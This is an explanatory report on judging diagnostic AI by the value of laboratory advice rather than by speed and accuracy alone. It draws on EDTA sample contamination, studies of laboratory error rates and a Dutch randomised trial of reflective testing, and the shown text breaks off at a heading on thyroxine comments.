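# Evaluating diagnostic AI on consultative value rather than speed and accuracy alone

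## What does a diagnostic laboratory provide besides a result?

A diagnostic laboratory examines blood, urine, tissue and other samples from patients and reports its findings to the clinicians who treat them. AI programs now do some of this work. They classify images of cells, look for disease in blood test results and suggest diagnoses from written case descriptions. Researchers usually judge these programs by their accuracy and speed.

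Besides reporting results, a laboratory's specialists, who may be pathologists, clinical biochemists or clinical scientists, advise doctors on which test to order, whether to believe the result, what it means for the patient and what to do next. Consultative value is how much this advice improves decisions about the patient, compared with the result alone. Even correct advice has no consultative value if the doctor would have made the same decision without it, and advice that leads a doctor to abandon a good decision has negative value.

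### From the question to the action

In the 1970s the American pathologist George Lundberg described laboratory testing as a "brain-to-brain loop". It begins with a question in the doctor's mind and ends when the doctor receives an answer and acts on it. Plebani and Lippi (2011), in *Closing the brain-to-brain loop in laboratory testing*, list nine steps: ordering, collection, identification, transportation, separation, analysis, reporting, interpretation and action.

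In an ordinary case, a general practitioner has started a 60-year-old woman on a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium, and some weeks later wants to check her potassium and kidneys. The doctor orders potassium, creatinine (a waste product that shows how well the kidneys filter), calcium, the enzyme alkaline phosphatase (ALP) and a full blood count. A nurse draws the blood, fills two tubes and labels them, and a courier drives them to the hospital. Laboratory staff register the tubes and spin one to separate the serum, the clear liquid, from the cells. An analyser measures the serum, and the laboratory sends a report. The doctor interprets it and decides whether to change the drug.

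Laboratories call this whole chain the total testing process. Everything before the measurement is pre-analytical, the measurement itself is analytical, and everything after it is post-analytical. Definitions differ on where the process starts and ends. ISO 15189 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), the international standard for medical laboratories, starts the pre-analytical phase at the user's request and ends the post-analytical phase with reporting, storage and waste disposal. That leaves out the thinking that led to the request and what happens after the report is sent, when somebody still has to notice it, interpret it, use it, follow it up and document it. Plebani (2024) criticises the second omission in *Harmonizing the post-analytical phase*. Some authors call these outer steps "pre-pre-analytical" and "post-post-analytical". Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues (2020),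 in *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, include them in the pre- and post-analytical phases, which is simpler and still covers every step.

A chain that runs all the way to the action may still be an open loop, which in engineering means a system that has no feedback and so cannot correct its own mistakes. Plebani and Lippi argue that much laboratory testing still works this way. If the nurse in the example spoils a sample and never hears about it, the next sample will be spoiled too. Lundberg himself later said that stopping at the action was not enough, because what matters is whether the test helped the patient.

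### How a sample produces a false high potassium

Suppose the nurse draws the blood into a syringe, takes the caps off the tubes and fills them by hand. The tube for the full blood count contains potassium-EDTA, an anticoagulant that binds metal ions, including the calcium blood needs to clot. The nurse fills this tube first, and the tip of the syringe picks up a little EDTA and carries some of it into the serum tube.

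Lorde, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Potassium ethylenediaminetetraacetic acid (kEDTA) sample cross-contamination*, trace kEDTA contamination almost entirely to "open" blood-taking, in which staff uncap the tubes. In closed systems, a needle pierces the stopper of a capped tube, and experiments with these systems have produced no contamination even when the tubes were filled in the wrong order. They also describe an investigation in which Asif and colleagues tracked down the staff behind contaminated samples. All 52 who remembered taking the blood also remembered opening the tubes.

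The EDTA then changes several results at once. Potassium rises because the EDTA is a potassium salt. Each molecule of the common form, K2EDTA, contains two potassium ions, and each molecule of K3EDTA contains three. If the serum contains 1.0 mmol/L of EDTA (millimoles per litre, a unit of concentration), its potassium rises by 2.0 or 3.0 mmol/L. With K2EDTA, a patient with a healthy potassium of 4.3 mmol/L would appear to have 6.3, well above the usual upper limit of about 5.3.

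Measured calcium falls instead. Most analysers measure calcium by adding a dye that changes colour when it binds the metal. EDTA binds calcium more tightly than the dye does, so the test misses the calcium bound to EDTA. Each EDTA molecule binds one calcium ion, so 1.0 mmol/L of EDTA can lower the result by nearly 1.0 mmol/L, from a true 2.35 to about 1.4.

ALP falls for a different reason. The enzyme contains zinc and needs magnesium to work, and EDTA removes the zinc, eventually irreversibly. But this takes time and a lot of EDTA. In an experiment by Kalaria and colleagues, reported by Lorde and colleagues, ALP did not change at EDTA concentrations up to 0.89 mmol/L, but fell by 7.1% at 1.86 mmol/L and by 54.1% at 3.66 mmol/L. So the textbook pattern of high potassium, low calcium and low ALP is a sign of heavy contamination. In the example, the ALP would look almost normal.

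ISO defines measurement accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value of the quantity measured. If the analyser works perfectly, the potassium result is accurate by that definition, because the tube does contain 6.3 mmol/L. But the doctor wanted to know the potassium in the woman's blood, and for that the result is 2.0 mmol/L too high. Recalibrating the analyser or rerunning the same tube will not help, because the result will be the same. A truly high potassium (hyperkalaemia) can stop the heart, so doctors treat it as an emergency, and emergency treatment to lower a potassium that was actually normal can do harm. Contamination can also hide a dangerously low potassium by raising it into the normal range.

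### Accuracy and speed in numbers

Diagnostic accuracy, as distinct from measurement accuracy, is how well the output of a test or AI system agrees with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether the condition is present. It is usually expressed as sensitivity, the share of people or samples with the condition that the test correctly flags, and specificity, the share without the condition that it correctly clears.

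Contamination is an example. Cornes, Ford and Gama (2008) measured EDTA directly, as the reference standard, in samples with a potassium of 6.0 mmol/L or more, and examined how well low results on other tests would have revealed the contamination. The table restates their figures, which Lorde and colleagues reproduce, for 100 contaminated and 100 clean samples.

| Warning sign | Sensitivity | Specificity | Contaminated samples missed | Clean samples wrongly suspected |
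|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low calcium | 80% | 92% | 20 | 8 |
| Low magnesium | 80% | 95% | 20 | 5 |
| Low zinc | 100% | 63% | 0 | 37 |
| Low ALP | 29% | 99% | 71 | 1 |

Many of the misses occur because a small amount of K3EDTA can raise potassium without making anything else on the report look odd. If a patient has a potassium of 5.1 mmol/L and a calcium of 2.55 mmol/L, both normal, contaminating the sample with only 0.3 mmol/L of K3EDTA raises the measured potassium to 6.0 and lowers the calcium to about 2.25, which is still normal.

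The chance that a single flag is correct depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the two percentages. In a survey of five laboratories, contamination accounted for 4.1% of samples with a potassium of 6.0 or more. Out of 1,000 such samples, 41 would be contaminated, and low calcium would flag about 33 of them. It would also flag about 77 of the 959 clean ones. Even with 92% specificity, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

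Turnaround time is the time between two stated points in the testing process, so it depends on which points are chosen. If the nurse draws the blood at 9:00, the tube reaches the laboratory at 11:30 and the report goes out at 12:15, the turnaround time is 45 minutes from arrival and three and a quarter hours from the draw. If the doctor doesn't open the report until 16:00, the time from the draw to the doctor seeing the result is seven hours.

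An AI system might read the woman's report and answer "hyperkalaemia" within a second. Evaluators who use the laboratory's own potassium value as their reference standard will score that answer as both accurate and fast, even though it points the doctor towards treating a healthy patient.

### Five tasks of advice

Besides providing a result, a specialist could help with five tasks: choosing the test, judging whether the sample can be trusted, interpreting the result in context, proposing the next step, and making sure the message is understood.

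A laboratory can help the doctor choose tests before anyone draws blood. The potassium and creatinine tests address the doctor's question about the drug. The case for adding calcium and ALP is weaker, because laboratories commonly set reference ranges so that 5% of healthy people fall outside them. Ten independent tests on a healthy person have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "abnormal" result, which can lead to further tests. The laboratory can also suggest a test that the doctor has not thought of.

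A specialist who doubts the sample looks for results that do not fit together, such as high potassium with low calcium, and can then measure EDTA directly or ask how the nurse took the blood. The specialist has to judge the sample before interpreting the results, because careful interpretation cannot make up for a spoiled sample.

Interpreting the result in context means working out what a potassium of 6.3 indicates in this woman. Her creatinine is normal, and according to the summary of *Spurious hyperkalaemia*, in the BMJ, true hyperkalaemia is rare when the kidneys work normally. Her previous potassium was 4.3. But the new drug could have caused a real rise. A patient with failing kidneys who had missed dialysis would need immediate treatment for the same result.

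The next step is to draw a fresh sample urgently with a closed system, and perhaps to take a heart tracing in the meantime in case the result is real. The specialist can also salvage some results from the first sample. EDTA does not affect the creatinine result, so the laboratory can withhold the potassium and calcium but still report the creatinine, which answers the doctor's question about the kidneys without waiting for the new sample. Kalaria and colleagues recommend this for laboratories that have checked which of their own methods EDTA affects.

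Making sure the message is understood is the easiest task to overlook. A warning in small print under a column of figures may go unread, and a phone call may reach a colleague who has never met the patient. For results that suggest immediate danger, ISO requires the laboratory to notify someone, record who received the result and whether they took it down correctly, and have a plan for when no responsible person answers. Plebani makes the broader point that Lundberg's loop is complete only when the physician has received the information and interpreted it correctly.

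### Comments and added tests

Laboratories give much of this advice in interpretative comments, text added to a report that says what the results mean for this patient or what to do next. *Preparing Laboratories for Interconnected Health Care* (Bietenbeck and Streichert, 2021) sorts the remarks on laboratory reports into four groups: interpretations, warnings that a measurement is less certain than usual, administrative notes, and flags such as "high" or "low". Only the interpretations and warnings provide much of the advice described above. A flag on the woman's potassium would make matters worse by drawing attention to the false number.

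A coded comment is a standard text that a laboratory adds to a report whenever a result meets a set condition. The laboratory that Kalaria and colleagues studied used coded comments for samples contaminated with EDTA. From 0.15 mmol/L of EDTA, it reported possible contamination and asked for a repeat. From 0.20 mmol/L, it stated that the sample was contaminated, suggested an urgent repeat and left out the affected results. Both comments also gave feedback to the person who had taken the blood by explaining how to do it properly. Contamination became less common after the laboratory introduced the comments.

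A specialist writes an individual comment for a particular patient after looking at the case. In the survey *Laboratory test result interpretation for primary care doctors in South Africa*, a number of doctors said that the comments they received were general information that took no account of the patient's age, sex, clinical picture or earlier results and recommended no further tests or treatment. The same doctors praised some private laboratories where pathologists wrote the comments. Coded text is cheap and consistent, though, and it may be enough for contamination, because the advice hardly varies between patients.

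Added tests can also follow either a fixed rule or a specialist's judgment. In reflex testing, a rule automatically triggers a further test. At the Royal Wolverhampton hospitals in England, where Lorde and colleagues work, the laboratory measures EDTA whenever potassium is 6.0 or more, or when adjusted calcium is 1.80 or less and potassium is normal. In reflective testing, a specialist considers the case and then decides what to add. The Wolverhampton biochemists may request an EDTA test if, for example, they see an unexplained low ALP or iron.

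Cornes's *Case report of unexplained hypocalcaemia in a slightly haemolysed sample* describes the consequences of a gap in a laboratory rule. A healthy young adult with flu-like symptoms had blood tests purely for reassurance. Some red cells in the sample had burst (haemolysis), which releases potassium, so the laboratory withheld the potassium result. The calcium was dangerously low at 1.65 mmol/L, and the ALP was just under its range at 29. The laboratory checked for EDTA contamination only after a high potassium result, so with no potassium reported, the check was not done. Staff phoned the calcium result through that evening, as they should with a critical value, and the patient went to the emergency department for a new sample. This time the calcium was 2.32 mmol/L and the ALP was 65.

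Cornes concludes that EDTA contamination was the most likely cause, and the low calcium fits. But nobody measured the EDTA, and the ALP fell further than Kalaria's experiment would predict for such a modest drop in calcium, so the explanation is only probable. Whatever the cause, a specialist who saw that calcium in a well young person had reason to doubt the sample, and could have added tests for magnesium, zinc or EDTA on the same tube before anyone called the patient in. Cornes also faults the original request, because the doctor already suspected a virus that needed no treatment.

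### The duty to advise

Advice of this kind is part of what accreditation demands. The current edition of ISO 15189 dates from December 2022, and ILAC's *ISO 15189:2022 for medical labs published*, a notice from the international association of accreditation bodies, gave laboratories until December 2025 to adopt it. In clause 5.3.3, ISO makes management responsible for seeing that patients and users can get the advice and interpretation they need. Each laboratory must also set up a way to talk with its users, "when applicable", about four matters:

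- the choice and use of tests, including the type of sample, the clinical indications, the limits of the method and how often to repeat the test
- professional judgement on what results mean
- the effective use of laboratory tests in general
- scientific and logistical problems, such as samples that fail the acceptance criteria

The *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, marks the clause as new and notes that it expands the earlier requirement to provide advice and interpretation. Under other clauses, when a laboratory accepts a compromised sample because it is critical or irreplaceable, the report must name the problem and, where applicable, advise caution. Reports must also comment, where applicable, on sample quality that could undermine the clinical value of a result.

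Most of the five tasks are recognisable here. Proposing the next step is the least explicit, because ISO mentions advice on further tests only in a note to its definition of a laboratory, as something a laboratory "can" provide. The standard is also firmer about providing advice than about showing that it helps. It calls for laboratories to join external quality assessment schemes, which send the same samples or cases to many laboratories and grade their answers, including their interpretation of results. But its examples of quality indicators are unacceptable samples, registration errors, corrected reports and turnaround times, none of which measures how often advice improved a decision.

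Bietenbeck and Streichert point out that software increasingly extracts single values from reports, so they want every warning attached electronically to each measurement it affects. Otherwise, a program that collects only the woman's potassium will receive 6.3 without the warning about EDTA.

Software can now give advice too. Much of the earlier diagnostic AI returned a label or a probability, but a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can write interpretations and answer questions. It can produce advice on all five tasks, from suggesting a test to explaining a result in plain words.

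## Where in the testing process do errors arise?

How much a laboratory's advice can help depends on where testing goes wrong. Researchers have counted laboratory errors for decades, usually by the three phases of the total testing process, and have found that most occur before the measurement. The counts vary with the method, though, and largely miss the errors doctors make in choosing tests and using the results.

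### Two counts in Padua

Two much-cited counts come from the university hospital in Padua, Italy. In *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, Plebani and Carraro (1997) studied the hospital's laboratory for urgent ("stat") tests, monitoring four departments (internal medicine, nephrology, surgery and intensive care) for three months. They found 189 mistakes among 40,490 analyses (0.47%). Of the mistakes, 68.2% were pre-analytical, 13.3% analytical and 18.5% post-analytical. About three quarters did not affect the patient's outcome, but 37 patients had inappropriate further investigations, and 12 received inappropriate care or an inappropriate change of treatment.

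The same two researchers repeated the study in 2006 and reported it in *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Carraro and Plebani, 2007). They asked doctors and nurses to look carefully at every result and record any that seemed wrong, and a laboratory physician visited the wards each day to examine the suspect results. Ward staff questioned 393 findings among 51,746 analyses, and the researchers confirmed 160 as laboratory errors, or 0.31% of all analyses. This time, 61.9% of the errors were pre-analytical, 15% analytical and 23.1% post-analytical.

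These percentages are shares of the errors. The analytical share rose between the two studies even though analytical errors fell from about 6.2 to 4.6 per 10,000 analyses. It rose only because pre-analytical errors fell faster, from about 32 to 19 per 10,000. Much of that fall came from having fewer samples contaminated with fluid from a patient's drip. According to Mrazek and colleagues, these went from 20.6% of the errors to 1.9%, which Carraro and Plebani attributed to corrective action.

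The second study counted an error only if somebody on the ward noticed it. Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007), a commentary by a specialist in laboratory quality control, points out that if laboratory staff spot a mismatched tube and ask for another, the ward may never see a questionable result. The ward will also probably not notice when an analyser drifts out of control but its results still look plausible. Westgard also reports that a single problem with the laboratory's computer system caused all the post-analytical errors in the second study, so none of the 23.1% came from doctors misreading results. The first study's definition of a mistake covered only the steps from ordering tests to reporting results, which excluded misreading.

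### Incident reports and laboratory records

In *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023) studied voluntary reports of mishaps filed by staff at the University Medical Center Utrecht in 2017 and 2018. They read the first 600 of 949 reports about diagnostic testing, kept the 327 that concerned laboratory tests, and assigned each to one of 36 steps in the testing process. They placed 77.1% of the errors before the analysis, 13.5% during it and 8.0% after it, and could not classify the rest. The most common errors included wrong orders (29 reports), lost specimens (26) and unsuitable containers (24).

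In *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors*, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much larger count from a core laboratory in St. Louis. They combined incident reports and interventions by laboratory staff with automated reports from the laboratory's computer system, and recorded 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results (0.23%) over 17 months. Haemolysis (burst red cells) accounted for 69.6% of the errors.

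| Study | How errors came to light | Errors | Pre-analytical | Analytical | Post-analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plebani and Carraro, 1997 | Monitoring of four departments | 189 | 68.2% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Carraro and Plebani, 2007 | Ward staff questioned results | 160 | 61.9% | 15% | 23.1% |
| Van Moll and colleagues | Voluntary incident reports | 327 | 77.1% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, all errors | Staff, incident reports and automated records | 87,317 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
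| Lin and colleagues, without haemolysis | The same | 26,569 | 94.6% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

In all four studies, most recorded errors are pre-analytical, but the size of the majority varies. Laboratories can measure haemolysis automatically, so a count that uses those measurements includes thousands of spoiled samples that no doctor would have questioned.

The overall rate depends just as much on what researchers count. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics and Associated Factors* reported an error prevalence of 12.44% at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia, about 40 times the rate in the second Padua study. Much of the difference seems to come from incomplete request forms. All 12,402 forms lacked the patient's clinical history. Most laboratories would not call that an error, but a specialist advising on the result cannot interpret it in context without knowing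 why the doctor ordered the test.

### How often errors do harm

Pre-analytical errors are common partly because they are easy to catch. According to *When Numbers Lie*, a case report on a falsely low haemoglobin that led to unnecessary interventions, laboratories catch many of them and reject the sample before releasing a result. The patient then needs a new blood draw, which is inconvenient and causes a delay but seldom serious harm. A wrong result that leaves the laboratory is more dangerous because clinicians may base treatment on it.

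The Utrecht reports fit this explanation. Van Moll and colleagues called harm "major" if, for example, staff started the wrong treatment because of a wrong result, and "disastrous" if the patient died, nearly died or suffered permanent disability. Harm was major or disastrous in 10 of 252 pre-analytical cases (4%), 8 of 44 analytical cases (18%) and 7 of 26 post-analytical cases (27%). Pre-analytical errors still caused the most serious harms because there were so many of them. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 25 serious cases, all from one hospital, and the outcome was unknown in another 30.

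One of the analytical cases involved a baby whose measured lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, jumped from 51 to 858 in a day. Doctors suspected pancreatitis and started giving extra fluids. An ultrasound the next day showed no sign of the disease, a new sample gave 41, and the laboratory got 28 when it reanalysed the original sample. Comparing the 858 with the previous day's result, which laboratories call a delta check, would have flagged it as suspect, although real pancreatitis can also cause a sudden rise.

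Westgard makes a stronger claim about Padua, that 24 of the 46 errors that led to inappropriate care in the second study were analytical. But analytical errors made up 15% of the study's 160 errors, which is also 24, so every one of them would have had to affect care. That is possible, since ward staff are more likely to notice errors with consequences, but the claim may also be a mistake.

None of these studies can establish how often errors happen. Van Moll and colleagues state that their data give no estimate of incidence because staff choose what to report. Plebani (2009), in *The detection and prevention of errors in laboratory medicine*, adds that laboratory professionals are reluctant to disclose their errors for fear of blame, and that doctors seldom think of laboratory errors as a cause of harm.

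Some errors also look like real results. Immunoassays, which use antibodies to measure hormones and many other substances, can give a false value when something in the patient's blood, often another antibody, interferes with the test. Repeating the test the same way gives the same wrong answer, and ordinary quality control does not detect it. In *Averting Potential Misinterpretations and Diagnostic Misapplications of Misleading Laboratory Results*, Ismail (2026) puts the frequency of such results between 0.5%, based on the only prospective study, and 4%, based on retrospective studies. Even the lower figure is about ten times the rate of analytical errors in the second Padua study, which was not limited to immunoassays.

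Ismail's examples are case reports, so they cannot show how often harm follows, but some of the harm was severe. Surgeons removed one woman's womb and ovaries after a high oestradiol result. Her oestradiol did not fall after the operation, and further analysis then showed that the original result was wrong. Another patient took high doses of thyroxine for 18 months because of a false thyroid result.

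### High potassium in an emergency department

The error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% covers all results, most of which are unremarkable. Errors can be far more common among abnormal results, which are the ones doctors mainly act on. The 60-year-old woman's false potassium of 6.3 mmol/L illustrates a frequent problem.

In *Hyperkalemia or Not*, Stephan, Riede and colleagues (2024) reviewed three years of emergency department records from University Hospital Basel. They selected 2,440 patients whose first potassium result was 5.0 mmol/L or more and whose doctor ordered a second measurement the same day. In 864 of them (35%), the second result was normal. The first sample showed haemolysis in 597 of these cases, which probably explains the high value. The other 267 had no clear cause.

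The first potassium level was little help in telling confirmed results from unconfirmed ones, because the median was 5.4 in both groups. An extremely high level could help, since the highest unconfirmed result was 29.9, which no living patient could have, while the highest confirmed result was 10.3.

The researchers warn that some of the 864 patients may really have had high potassium for a short time, for example during a brief disturbance of the blood's acidity, and that the second result may sometimes have been falsely low. Their conclusion that a third of *all* high potassium samples in the department were false goes beyond their data. They studied only patients who had a repeat test, and doctors presumably repeated the test more often when they doubted the first result. The threshold was also low enough that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 would classify the first result as false. The study supports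 the narrower conclusion that when emergency doctors in Basel rechecked a high potassium, it was normal about one time in three.

### Choosing the wrong test

The studies in the table provide very little evidence about whether the doctor ordered the right test. Ward staff who check results for mistakes have no reason to question an accurate result from the wrong test, and a test that nobody ordered produces no result to check. Laposata and Dighe (2007), in *"Pre-pre" and "post-post" analytical error*, note that few studies have examined errors in choosing tests or interpreting them. In their survey of doctors who used their laboratory, the most common ordering error appeared to be ordering the wrong test.

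The available estimates of inappropriate test selection are much higher than the error rates above. Mrazek and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhi and colleagues that found average rates of 20.6% for unnecessary testing and about 45% for failure to order a needed test, though the second figure is based on only a few studies. These estimates are less reliable than counts of errors such as broken tubes, because reviewers have to judge which tests were appropriate and their criteria differ. Mrazek and colleagues still conclude that inappropriate test selection is the most common error in the testing process.

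Doctors are often unsure which tests to order. Hickner, Thompson and colleagues (2014) surveyed family doctors and general internists in the United States for *Primary Care Physicians' Challenges in Ordering Clinical Laboratory Tests and Interpreting Results*. The doctors ordered diagnostic tests in 31.4% of their patient visits, and in 14.7% of those visits they were uncertain what to order. At the average of 81 visits a week, that is nearly four patients a week per doctor. Confusing names caused some of the difficulty. A fifth of the doctors had serious trouble with tests that went by several names, and nearly as many with panels that had the same name but contained different tests.

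### Uncertain and mistaken interpretations

The same American doctors were uncertain how to interpret the results in 8.3% of visits with diagnostic tests, or about two patients a week. In the South African survey, the figure was about 17%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American one is a share of patient visits and the South African one is a share of tests. *Laboratory test result interpretation for primary care doctors in South Africa* describes its figure as a share of "diagnostic encounters", but it is based on tests: the average doctor ordered 24 a week and was unsure about four.

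Both surveys also had very low response rates, with replies from 1,768 American doctors (5.6% of those invited) and 552 South African doctors (7%). Doctors who find laboratory tests difficult may have been more likely to answer, which would make the figures for uncertainty too high. But Hickner and colleagues suspect that doctors reported too little uncertainty because they were overconfident and wanted to look competent.

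Uncertainty is different from error, because a doctor who is unsure can look up the answer, repeat the test or ask someone. In the American survey, only 6% asked a laboratory professional at least once a week, although many more found such advice useful. About a third of the South African doctors said that not knowing whom to contact was an important reason they didn't call the laboratory more often. A doctor who misreads a result with complete confidence is more dangerous, and a survey about uncertainty cannot detect such mistakes.

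Incident reports rarely detect misinterpreted results either. Of the 327 errors reported in Utrecht, only one was a clinician's misinterpretation of a result. Such errors are much more common in malpractice claims. In a study by Gandhi and colleagues of missed and delayed diagnoses outside hospital, which both van Moll and Mrazek cite, incorrect interpretation of a test contributed to 37% of the claims, and failure to order the right test contributed to 55%. Patients sue over serious harm, so claims overrepresent the errors that cause it. But the single case in Utrecht is a poor guide to how often doctors misread results, because they usually don't know they have done so and therefore don't report it.

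### Misread pathology reports

In much of pathology, the result is a written description of tissue examined under a microscope, which a surgeon or another clinician has to understand. Powsner and colleagues tested how well surgeons understood such reports at Yale in their 2000 paper *Clinicians Are From Mars and Pathologists Are From Venus*. They found that surgeons misunderstood the reports 30% of the time, according to Titus (2003) in *Clinicians talk shop*.

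A later review, *Addressing the Diagnostic Miscommunication in Pathology*, reports that up to a third of clinicians do not *always* understand pathology reports. The number is similar, but the finding is much weaker, since a clinician who misunderstands one report in a hundred would count. The review attributes the misunderstandings to specialist jargon, competing versions of cancer grading and staging systems, and phrases that express uncertainty.

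The clinicians Titus interviewed had similar complaints. One urologist wanted the conclusion at the top because he had to read three paragraphs of a negative report to make sure it did not mention cancer. An oesophageal specialist described patients who arrived in a panic after someone had wrongly told them they would die of cancer. He blamed pathologists who used the wrong terms for a condition that can precede cancer.

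Errors can arise even when doctors talk to each other. During an operation, a surgeon may send tissue to a pathologist and wait for a preliminary diagnosis. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a 2023 study that compared the diagnoses pathologists recorded in these consultations with those surgeons dictated in their notes. The two differed in some cases, most often when there were several specimens or the pathologist had put off a diagnosis.

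### Results that nobody follows up

Sometimes the doctor never sees the result. Patients often leave hospital before all their tests are back, and Mrazek and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors were unaware of 61.6% of the late results that might have called for action. Of the results they missed, 37.1% would have required a change in diagnosis or treatment, and 12.6% needed urgent action. Corrections can also fail to reach the responsible person. In another study that Mrazek and colleagues describe, laboratories corrected only 0.01% of reported results, but recorded telling that person in just 58% of cases.

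In other cases the result arrives, but nobody tells the patient or changes the treatment. Schiff and colleagues found that at least 2% of patients with a thyroid-stimulating hormone of 20 mIU/L or more, a strong sign of an underactive thyroid, had not heard about the result or the possible diagnosis. In a separate study in an outpatient clinic, they found that 2% of potassium prescriptions went to patients whose potassium was already 5.3 mmol/L or higher, and they found no evidence that anyone had contacted these patients.

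Estimates for abnormal results in general are much higher. Mrazek and colleagues give a failure rate of up to 26.2%, but this includes patients whose doctor told them without recording it. Some British general practices report that up to a third of patients are not told about abnormal results, according to *Routine failures in the process for blood testing*. These are the worst figures from a range, and the typical practice may do much better. The true rate is hard to know because primary care has no systematic way of reporting such errors (*Test result communication in primary care*).

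A nephrologist Titus interviewed had been an expert witness in such a case. A radiologist reviewing the films from a kidney biopsy noticed an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, and dictated the finding into a report. Six months later the aneurysm burst and the patient died. The radiologist argued in defence that the finding had been in the report.

### Errors that a test on clean data can reveal

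Suppose evaluators want to measure how accurately an AI system interprets laboratory results. They assemble a set of cases, remove spoiled samples and mismatched records, attach the correct diagnosis to each case and count how often the AI's diagnosis matches it. The table shows whether such a test could reveal each of the errors above.

| Error | Revealed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting a correct result or a good image | Yes | The AI's answer disagrees with the correct diagnosis |
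| Ordering the wrong test, or omitting the right one | No | The evaluators have already chosen the tests |
| Trusting a haemolysed or contaminated sample | No | The evaluators have removed these samples |
| Attaching a result to the wrong patient | No | Every record in the set belongs to the right patient |
| Believing a false immunoassay result | No | Properly cleaned data contain none |
| Misunderstanding a correct report | No | Scoring stops at the AI's answer, before a doctor reads it |
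| Failing to follow up a result | No | The test involves no patient who needs a call or treatment |

AI that looks for bad samples therefore needs a test set that contains them.

The Utrecht reports show roughly how many errors fall outside the first row. Seven of the 327 errors occurred when a laboratory specialist analysed the material, and one when a clinician misinterpreted the result, 2.4% in total. That figure is surely too low, because people seldom report misreadings. Misinterpretation was far more prominent in the malpractice claims, but failure to order the right test was even more common. An AI system could score 100% on clean data without preventing any of those failures.

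## Does laboratory advice change how patients are treated?

A specialist could help prevent most of the failures in that table by suggesting a better test, questioning a sample or explaining a result. Researchers disagree about how much such advice helps. In a Dutch trial, doctors managed patients much better when a laboratory specialist advised them. In an English comparison of two hospital groups, patients' results were almost the same whether or not the laboratory added comments.

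The studies also measured different things. Some researchers asked doctors whether they liked the advice, some examined what doctors did, and a few looked at measurements from patients.

### What doctors think of the advice

People who order laboratory tests generally appreciate advice on interpreting the results, but evidence that this advice affects patients is more limited and inconsistent (Kilpatrick, 2026). Kilpatrick's draft guideline for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists, *Managing the clinical authorisation workload associated with laboratory medicine reports*, supports the first point with Barlow's two surveys of general practitioners (GPs) and nurse practitioners in England, published in 2008 and 2009.

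Doctors can find laboratory advice useful even when it doesn't change how they treat the patient. In *Laboratory input. General practitioners positive about reflective testing*, Oosterhuis, Keuren and colleagues (2009) asked Dutch GPs to judge 200 reports on their own patients to which the laboratory had added tests and comments. The GPs called the service useful in 99% of cases but said it had affected what they did in only 53%. The 53% is the GPs' own estimate, and nobody checked what they would have done without the added tests and comments.

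Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital were also enthusiastic about written interpretations of complex blood-clotting tests. Slides from ARUP, a reference laboratory in Utah, describe a 2000 survey that asked each doctor about one of their own cases and got all 100 questionnaires back. Nearly half of the doctors said the interpretation had shortened the time to diagnosis, according to AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The full response rules out nonresponse bias, but the time saved is still only the doctors' impression.

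### A randomised trial of reflective testing

The best evidence that advice changes treatment comes from a trial at a hospital laboratory in Heerlen, the Netherlands, described in *Reflective testing* (Oosterhuis, Venne and colleagues, 2021). Every day, software flagged abnormal results and large changes from earlier results in blood tests ordered by GPs. One laboratory specialist then checked each patient's history in the hospital records and decided whether to run further tests on the same blood.

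A patient with low haemoglobin and small red cells may lack iron or may have thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Measuring ferritin, a protein that stores iron, helps tell them apart. A patient with high bilirubin, a yellow pigment the liver clears from the blood, may have liver disease or only Gilbert's syndrome, which is harmless. Two more tests can help show which.

The researchers randomly divided 600 suitable reports into two equal groups. In one group, the GP received the extra results with a comment. In the other, the GP received only the results they had ordered. The researchers excluded 79 cases in which the extra tests did not confirm the diagnosis the specialist suspected. They asked the other 521 patients for permission to read their GP's records, and 270 agreed.

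Six months after the tests, a panel of a GP, a hospital physician and a laboratory specialist read summaries of the records without knowing which group each patient was in. They judged both what each patient's own GP had planned and what that GP had done.

| Panel's judgement | With reflective testing (148 patients) | Without (122 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan adequate | 119 (80%) | 69 (57%) |
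| Action adequate | 104 (70%) | 57 (47%) |
| Action neutral | 29 (20%) | 37 (30%) |
| Action not adequate | 15 (10%) | 28 (23%) |

GPs took adequate action about 23 percentage points more often with the advice than without it. With so few patients, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 35 points. In both groups, adequate plans were about ten points more common than adequate actions. The advice helped GPs form better plans but apparently didn't help them carry those plans out.

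The estimated gain of one more patient in four applies to cases in which the specialist had found something to report. Software had already picked out the unusual results, the specialist had chosen which cases to pursue, and the researchers had dropped those in which the extra tests did not confirm the suspicion. The estimate would be far too high for all the blood tests that GPs order.

The panel also saw the extra results for both groups, so it judged the GPs in the control group partly on information that the laboratory had not given them. That is a reasonable way to find out what the information is worth, but it doesn't show that those GPs reasoned badly. The panel judged only records, and nobody measured whether the patients felt better or lived longer. AHRQ considers it unclear how much of the improvement came from better diagnosis.

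In *Reflex and reflective testing*, an editorial on the trial, Murphy (2021) praises its design but has several reservations. The researchers evaluated added tests and comments together, so nobody can tell how much the comments contributed. They also did not report how many extra tests the specialist needed for each useful finding. The panel thought reflective testing useful in 84% of cases, but Murphy is not impressed, writing that any other finding would have been "astonishing, and deeply troubling".

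Murphy's other concern is that more patients agreed to take part in the group that received the advice than in the control group, and nobody knows why. Perhaps patients whose doctor had told them about a new finding were keener to help. The imbalance alone could not produce the whole result. If 26 more patients had joined the control group, making the groups equal, and the panel had rated the management of all 26 as adequate, the control group would still have reached only 56%. But another 225 patients stayed out of the trial, and how their GPs managed them is unknown.

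### Comments for patients taking thyroxine

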